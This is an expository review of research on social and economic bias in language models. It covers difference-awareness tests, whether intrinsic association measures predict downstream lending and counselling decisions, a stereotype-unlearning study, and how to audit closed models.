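In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to distinguish between groups. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating every group the same. Their own tests reward "difference awareness", the ability to recognise differences that matter.

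One classification divides bias tests into three types. Descriptive tests cover facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests cover what should happen, such as who should get a loan. Correlation tests measure associations without specifying whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. The PAR is a correlation test, which explains much of the disagreement between the three standards. Under balance and parity, a template is a question about how a model ought to portray people, while under accuracy it is a question of fact.

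Wang and colleagues consider correlation tests useful for finding problems to investigate, but too vague for measuring difference awareness. They point out that associating women with shopping may look harmful, but a model needs that association to recognise the stereotype. The same applies to poverty. One of their questions is whether it is more harmful to joke that Africans take out loans to buy food or that Europeans do. Their answer is the joke about Africans, because it matches an existing stereotype. A model with no association between Africans and poverty would have little basis for telling the two jokes apart.

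Their tests contain 16,000 questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups and half for equal treatment. The first score, DiffAware, is the share of correct answers when there is a real difference:

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C}$$

$A$ counts answers that pick the right group, $B$ those that pick the wrong one, and $C$ those that treat the groups as equal. The second score, CtxtAware, penalises distinctions where there should be none:

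$$\text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

Here $D$ and $E$ count answers that pick either group when the two should be treated alike. A model that always answers "both equally" scores 0 on DiffAware, and its CtxtAware is undefined because it never picks a group. A model that picks the right group in all 1,000 questions where the groups should be treated differently, but also picks a group in all 1,000 questions where they should be treated alike, scores 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware.

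Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on earlier fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware scores. In some cases, a model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer to "neither" after being told to be fair.

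*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that such failures occur because models may be able to recognise the differences but fall back on equal treatment as a simpler rule. Splitting the task into two steps, first identifying relevant differences and then deciding what follows from them, improved results across ten models and four sets of tests. If this explanation is right, a tuned model that gives equal answers may still have an underlying association between a group and poverty.

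The same approach could replace the PAR's ambiguous templates with clear questions. One descriptive question could be whether Black or White Americans had the higher poverty rate in 2025. A second could compare Asian and White Americans, whose rates are about equal. A normative question could be which of two loan applicants from different groups, with identical finances, is the better risk. A good model would distinguish between the groups in the first question and treat them alike in the other two.

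### Accurate about a group, wrong about a person

Even an accurate association can harm people if a bank uses it to judge them. If a lender assumed that every Black applicant was poor, and applicants resembled the Black population, the lender would be wrong about 83 percent of them. The same assumption about families headed by a woman with no spouse present would be wrong four times out of five.

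Gallegos and colleagues include a standard that addresses this directly. Individual fairness requires a model $\mathcal{M}$ to treat two people $x$ and $x'$ similarly if they are similar in the ways that matter for the task:

$$D(\mathcal{M}(x),\mathcal{M}(x'))\le d(x,x')$$

The left side measures how differently the model treats the two people, and the right side measures how different they are. If only income, debts and repayment history are relevant to a loan, two applicants who match on all three have a distance of 0. They must then have the same chance of getting the loan, whatever the poverty rates of their groups.

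A defender of using group information could object that two people with the same income may differ in whether their relatives could help them through a bad month, and that group statistics may contain some information about this. The objection is a real difficulty because individual fairness doesn't specify which differences count. But the official rates would justify only a small adjustment. For a Black applicant whose finances were unknown, they would raise the estimated chance of poverty from about 10 to 17 percent. Once the lender knows the applicant's income, little reason remains for even this adjustment.

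Relying on accurate differences between groups can also widen them. *Bias in Bios* (2019) studied programs that infer people's occupations from short biographies. The more women were outnumbered in an occupation, the less often the programs tended to recognise them in it, relative to men. Suppose that 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and that a recruiter's program recognises 60 percent of the women and 80 percent of the men. It finds 12 women and 64 men, so the share of women falls from 20 percent of surgeons to 16 percent of the recruiter's list. Where the original imbalance came from discrimination, the program adds to the injustice. A lender that turned down members of a poorer group because of the group's poverty would have a similar effect, since people who can't borrow find it harder to buy a home or start a business.

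## Does the ratio predict how models treat people in use?

A bank gives a language model a loan application with an income, debts and a repayment history, rather than a prompt such as "women are often seen as ...". It has often trained the model further on past loans. An association between women and poverty would affect the decision only if it remained after that training and still mattered alongside the applicant's actual finances. Researchers have compared intrinsic and downstream bias since 2020 and have mostly found a weak or inconsistent link. They used measures similar to the PAR, not the PAR itself.

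### Early tests on embeddings and masked models

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias in word embeddings correlates with bias in the programs that use them. They measured bias in the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test, which checks whether male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words. They made embeddings more or less biased, either by removing certain sentences from the training text or by moving the word vectors afterwards. They then used the embeddings in programs that detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun refers to, where a biased program might fail to connect "she" with "the farmer". Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, the two kinds of bias correlated moderately well under a handful of conditions, but under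 most conditions the correlation was absent or negative.

One possible reason is that the intrinsic and downstream tests measured different biases. It isn't obvious why an association between men and careers should affect how well a program detects abuse of women. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the downstream tests. This produced moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. Even embeddings with an association score of 0 left a gap of around 0.1 in the pronoun program's accuracy score, so an unbiased result on the intrinsic test did not guarantee a fair program.

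The choice of text matters as well. Earlier researchers found a strong correlation when they measured both kinds of bias on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) moved the intrinsic measurement to a different dataset, and the correlation disappeared ($r^2=0.025$). This is a bad sign for the PAR, because a template about a group's reputation is very different from a credit file. The choice of measure also affects the result. When Delobelle and colleagues trained five language models to predict occupations from biographies, one variant of the embedding test tracked the bias in that task closely, while CrowS-Pairs tracked it less well.

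*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) compared the gender associations of 13 masked models with how well each model served male and female users. It measured how often a model's top prediction for a missing word matched the word that men or women had chosen. The study found no sign that models with stronger associations served the two groups less equally. For example, the smaller RoBERTa had one of the strongest associations on Kurita and colleagues' score but one of the smallest performance gaps between men and women.

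This can happen because the words for a group need not be words that the group itself uses. In their thought experiment, people from the south use "northern" as an insult. A model trained on their text will link "northern" to negative feelings. Removing that link makes the model worse at understanding southerners, who use the word this way, and does nothing for northerners, who don't.

This result has limited relevance for lending, which depends on how a model classifies the person described in a file, not on how well it predicts that person's writing. It matters more for a bank's chatbot. The evidence is fairly rough, because Cabello and colleagues report only the direction of each correlation, and their three association measures often disagreed. For example, the larger cased version of BERT leaned towards women on one measure and towards men on the other two.

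### Retraining models to balance their answers

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi and colleagues tested what happens when someone removes an association from a given model, which a correlation across models can't show. They used the reversed form of the PAR, in which a model chooses between "women" and "men" as the answer to a question about money. They measured the gap between the probabilities of the stereotyped answer and its opposite. A gap of 0 means the two are equally likely.

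They then retrained three small, instruction-tuned models to close the gap. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Here the loss has four parts:

$$L=-\lambda_1L_{\text{unlearn}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{learn}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{gap}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{norm}}$$

$L_{\text{unlearn}}$ is large when the stereotyped answer is improbable, and its minus sign means that training makes that answer less likely. $L_{\text{learn}}$ rewards a higher probability for the opposite answer. $L_{\text{gap}}$ is the squared difference between the two probabilities, and including it keeps the model from replacing one stereotype with its reverse. $L_{\text{norm}}$ keeps the predictions for neutral questions close to those of the original model. The weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ set how much each term counts.

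| Model | Gap before | Gap after standard unlearning | Gap after the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.560 | 0.390 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.092 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 0.418 | 0.984 | 0.029 |

Standard unlearning, which leaves out the gap term, drove the probability of the stereotyped answer almost to zero in Gemma and Phi, so those models became more lopsided than before, in the opposite direction. The full method cut the gaps by 85 to 93 percent and hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text. It also reduced gender gaps on tests not used in training, although Phi's gap on CrowS-Pairs fell only from 0.631 to 0.600.

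#### Three measures of downstream fairness

Arzaghi and colleagues next fine-tuned the original and retrained versions of each model on three tasks: classifying people as good or bad credit risks, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and predicting whether someone has a job. For the training data, they turned each person's record into a short text. They measured the gap between men and women in three ways, which an invented credit classifier can illustrate. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would repay a loan.

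| | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60% | 52% | 0.08 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 80% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Approved, among those who would not | 30% | 25% | 0.05 |
| Classified correctly | 76% | 72% | 0.04 |

Demographic parity compares the approval rates regardless of who would repay, and the gap is 0.08. Equalized odds compares the approval rates separately for people who would repay and people who would not, then adds the two differences, for a gap of 0.15. Accuracy parity compares how often the classifier is right, and the gap is 0.04. Lower values are fairer on all three measures.

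#### What happened to credit, income and employment

The table shows the demographic parity gap of the fine-tuned classifiers before and after balancing.

| Model | Credit | Income | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.050 → 0.118 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.051 → 0.045 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.107 → 0.078 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.047 → 0.039 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.138 → 0.070 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.075 → 0.073 |

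The gap narrowed in eight of nine cases. If balancing had no effect and each case were a coin toss, the probability of eight or more narrowing would be 10/512, or about 0.02. This is consistent with the published p-value of 0.019 from a sign test, which counts improvements but ignores their size. Equalized odds also improved in eight cases, with the same p-value. Accuracy parity improved in seven, with a p-value of 0.089, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. One passage in the paper calls the improvements significant on all three measures, but a later one correctly leaves out accuracy parity. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which test only for improvement. Two-sided tests would double them to about 0.04 and 0.18.

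Llama's result on the credit dataset is the clear counterexample. Its demographic parity gap more than doubled, and its equalized odds gap rose from 0.130 to 0.240. The dataset has only 1,000 people, so chance may explain these increases. Chance may also explain the two largest improvements in demographic parity, for Phi and Gemma, which come from the same dataset.

The other improvements are small. Across all nine cases, the demographic parity gap fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points. On the income task, balancing removed most of each model's association but left about 97 percent of the downstream gap. Most of that gap must come from elsewhere, probably from the income data used to fine-tune the models.

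The employment result also shows that a smaller demographic parity gap isn't always an improvement. In that dataset, 51 percent of men and 41 percent of women had jobs, so a perfectly accurate classifier would have a gap of 0.10. All three classifiers already had smaller gaps than that, and balancing shrank them further. Equalized odds is a better guide here, because a perfect classifier would score 0. It improved by 0.010 to 0.030 for all three classifiers.

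The researchers also used the models to produce numerical features for a simple statistical classifier. Balancing improved 24 of 27 comparisons there, and the three exceptions all involved Gemma on credit. This supports the idea that balancing helps a little. Combining it with training data in which every person appears once as a man and once as a woman had a much larger effect on the employment task, cutting the demographic parity gaps from 0.071–0.084 to about 0.015.

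These results don't show that a model's ratio predicts its downstream bias. Before balancing, Phi had the smallest association gap of the three models but the largest demographic parity gap on every task. Phi's association gap also fell by the least in absolute terms, yet its demographic parity improved the most on average, so a larger reduction in the association doesn't reliably bring a larger gain in fairness. Arzaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments "do not establish a direct or monotonic relationship" between the two kinds of measure.

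The study also lacks a control for the effect of extra training. Balancing changes all of a model's parameters, so some of the effect might come from the training itself rather than from the weaker association. Retraining the same models on unrelated questions for the same number of steps would test this. The study covers only gender, which has much smaller PAR gaps than race in Falcon and Llama 2.

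### Models that reject stereotypes when asked

Developers now train chat models to avoid prejudiced answers, so asking a model directly about stereotypes is a poor test of its bias. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare such models to people who sincerely support equality but still show subtle biases. They designed two tests that need only a model's written answers. In one the model associates words with groups, and in the other it makes decisions that compare people from different groups. The tests revealed biases in closed models that looked unbiased on standard benchmarks.

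*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a blog post on this research, suggests that the biases survive fine-tuning because the new preferences largely disappear when prompts differ in kind from those used in that training. The post also warns that there is no agreed standard for whether to measure variation over prompts, training runs or models, so it is "not too hard" to find a setup with a large effect. A hidden association may therefore be real and still predict little about the model's behavior in ordinary use.

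*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether associations with status carry over into decisions. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which earlier research had tied to wealthy families in Santiago. Eight models divided 100 points among possible outcomes for a person with a given surname, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. They also scored fictional candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, with the same evidence in each case.

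| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Effect on decisions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.03 |

Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite surnames the most but had one of the weakest associations. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a link, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The stronger evidence against a link comes from five models, including Gemini and Claude, in which the effect was reliably smaller than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, even though some of these models made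 the strongest associations.

This study is probably the closest existing test of whether a PAR predicts decisions, but it differs from the PAR in important ways. It used the points that models stated in writing rather than token probabilities. Common surnames do not signal poverty, so the comparison covers only the upper half of the scale. Every candidate's file also contained four kinds of relevant evidence, which limited how much the surname could affect the points. Removing the explicit weights for this evidence produced no reliable advantage for elite surnames either.

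### How models treat poor people

Other studies tell the model outright that someone is poor, and test whether it counts this against them.

In SocioEval, Kumar and colleagues gave each model 240 questions, made by combining 40 templates with six pairs of classes. One question is whether an upper-class or a working-class person should get a client-facing job based on first impressions of their clothing. Nothing in the question could justify either choice, so any preference for a class counts as biased, while a refusal or an objection to the question counts as unbiased. The rate of biased answers varied by topic as well as by model. It was highest for questions about lifestyle (25 percent) and low for education (2 percent) and crime (0.3 percent).

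These rates do not show how often models disadvantaged the poorer person, since choosing the working-class applicant also counts as biased. Models showed the most bias between the upper and upper-middle classes (19 percent) and less between the upper and working classes (11 percent), which doesn't fit a simple prejudice against the poor. Low scores partly reflect models refusing to answer, and Kumar and colleagues observed that indirect signs of class, such as a neighbourhood, drew biased answers without triggering refusals. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding problems.

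*Born With a Silver Spoon?* (Singh, Keshari and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of test in a dataset called SilverSpoon. One part contains 3,000 dilemmas in which the model has to say who is in the wrong, such as when an unemployed parent steals food and a shop manager calls the police. A GPT-4 model sided with the poor person in only 157 cases, while the much smaller Yi-6B did so in 1,883. Singh and colleagues interpret the low numbers as a lack of empathy. But many of the dilemmas involve theft or fraud, and the dataset has no matching cases in which a rich person does the same thing, so a model that condemned all theft equally would look just as biased. The human annotators' answers also make the scores harder to interpret, because annotators from wealthy families sided with the poor person more often (47 percent) than those from poor families (36 percent).

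Another part of SilverSpoon is closer to the PAR. Models guessed a person's job from a name and a US city, and the researchers sorted the guesses into high-income and low-income work. For rich cities, the models guessed high-income jobs for 89 percent of men with White names, 90 percent with Indian names and 39 percent with Black names. For poor cities, the share fell to 60 percent for White names and rose slightly to 41 percent for Black names. The city seems to have affected the guesses mostly for White and Indian names, while men with Black names seem to have been given mostly low-income jobs in either kind of city.

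#### When the model has little else to go on

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six models to act as school counsellors and collected 243,000 answers on a four-point scale. They changed only the label for the student, such as "low-income", "affluent" or "Asian female", and compared the ratings with those for "a student". When the prompt included no other information about the student, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than an unlabelled student's and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher, a gap of almost one point between the two groups.

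Grades and attendance figures greatly reduced the effect. For social class labels, the average deviation fell from 0.31 points with the label alone to 0.08 with average grades. This may help explain why surnames had so little effect in Abdullah X's study, where every file contained a lot of evidence. It also suggests that an association is most likely to do harm in a vague request for advice and least likely in a detailed application. GPT-5.2 had the smallest biases of the six models, and Grok 4.1 Fast separated the classes the most.

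Part of the effect may be prediction rather than prejudice. One question was whether the student was heading for the service industry or a professional career, and low-income students do face more obstacles to a professional career. The recommendations are harder to defend, because a low-income student with good grades may benefit just as much from an ambitious plan as an affluent student would. In college counselling, the models rated low-income students 0.42 points lower and affluent students 0.47 points higher.

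The results for race show why a link to poverty does not determine how a model will treat a group. In college counselling, the newer models rated a student labelled only as an African American girl 0.37 points higher than an unlabelled student. Falcon and Llama 2 both linked Black people to poverty, and the newer models rated poor students lower. If the newer models shared that link and applied it to individuals, we would expect them to rate Black students lower too. Either they no longer make the association, or something else, such as training against racial bias, outweighs it. By contrast, the models rated Hispanic boys lower in some areas.

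Poor people can also receive worse service as users. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a stored profile of the user and asked them to identify emotions in short scenarios about other people. The right answer did not depend on the user. DeepSeek-R1 was correct 81.6 percent of the time with an advantaged user and 76.6 percent with a disadvantaged one. Several other strong models showed smaller gaps in the same direction, though Qwen2.5 7B did better with disadvantaged users. Adding any profile often lowered accuracy by more than the gap between the two kinds of user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90.9 percent without a profile to 80.1 percent with an advantaged user and 77.4 percent with a disadvantaged one.

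The table separates the tests that concern a group's association with money or status from those that concern treatment.

| Test | What the tester changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original PAR | The group in a sentence | Link between a group and poverty |
| SilverSpoon, job guesses (Singh and colleagues) | Name and city | Link between a group and well-paid work |
| Point allocation (Abdullah X) | Surname | Link between a surname and high status |
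| Scoring of candidates (Abdullah X) | Surname | Treatment of people with elite surnames |
| SocioEval (Kumar and colleagues) | The two classes on offer | Preference for one class over another |
| SilverSpoon, dilemmas (Singh and colleagues) | The poor person's situation | Moral judgement of poor people |
| School counselling (Adamczyk and colleagues) | Label for the student | Treatment of poor students and of racial groups |
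| Stored profiles (Fang and colleagues) | The user's background | Quality of service for poor users |

The two tests by Bai and colleagues also divide this way, with one for associations and one for decisions.

### From probabilities to yes or no

In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) audited six "decision models", which companies sell for sorting, routing and approving cases automatically. The models answered 70 kinds of yes-or-no question about people, including whether to grant a loan, a transplant or a visa. Havinga varied the person's age, race and gender in each question. Five of the six models favoured women over men by a small but significant 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. Most of the racial differences also favoured the non-White group.

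Predictions based on the PARs of Falcon and Llama 2 would have been the opposite, because both models link women to poverty more than they link men to it. The comparison is loose, since these are different models trained for a different purpose. Still, it is another reason not to infer which group a model's decisions will favor from which group it links to poverty.

The audit also shows how a slight preference can turn into a large one. An application usually uses the most probable answer, however close the alternatives were. When Cloudflare's model clef-flash predicted who wrote a child's phrase with no clue to gender, it gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 relative to "boy", but "girl" was the more probable of the two in 89 percent of cases. Similarly, a model with a PAR of 0.6 in every template would always give the poverty words more probability.

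In the decisions about people, the same step had little effect. Switching the person from a man to a woman changed only 34 to 110 of 3,150 answers, depending on the model. In all but one of the changed pairs, at least one of the two answers fell below the confidence level at which the model's makers suggest acting on an answer automatically. If the cutoff for a loan is 0.5, a model that gives a woman a 0.93 probability of approval and an otherwise identical man 0.95 approves both, but at 0.49 and 0.51 it approves only the man. The harm from a small bias therefore depends on how many applicants are close to the cutoff, which no test of associations can measure.

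### Can anyone compute the ratio for a closed model?

Anyone can calculate a PAR for Falcon or Llama 2 because their developers published the parameters, which lets users read every probability. Users of a closed model see only what the developer's interface returns, and they can't calculate the original PAR if it returns text without probabilities.

Some interfaces also return probabilities for a few of the most likely next tokens. These might include "poor" and "rich", but a word such as "low-paid" would usually be too improbable to appear, and it spans several tokens. It is unclear whether the leading general-purpose closed models currently return enough probabilities to calculate a full PAR. Even if they do, the result would describe an instruction-tuned model, while the PAR was designed for pretrained models.

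The developer of a closed model can reveal more. Jev, a closed decision model from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each answer that the user lists, and Havinga used these probabilities in the audit. A tester could list the 18 status words as options and add up the probabilities for each side. But the prompt would then contain the words, which changes the test. Jev also reports probabilities only in steps of 0.01, so the tester could not distinguish 0.001 from 0.004. On a second run of the same 9,450 requests, Jev gave a different top answer to 135, so the tester would need to repeat the measurement.

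Counting words in repeated completions would work with any interface, but it requires many completions. Suppose that status words make up 2 percent of a model's completions and the true PAR is 0.6. A thousand completions would contain about 20 status words, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.21. Reducing it to ±0.03 would take around 50,000 completions of a single sentence, and the original study used 843 templates for each group.

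Asking the model to state the probabilities takes far fewer resources, but the answer depends on how the tester asks. When Abdullah X allowed models to say that a surname was not enough to go on, GPT-5.4 Mini chose that option every time. When it had to distribute 100 points, it gave elite surnames 41 more high-status points than common ones. Neither response shows the model's probability for the next word.

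Decisions are easier to audit because the tester needs only the model's final answer. Adamczyk and colleagues collected a one-letter answer to each question from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek models through their official interfaces. A lender could test a model the same way with its own application forms, changing only the applicant's group or income.
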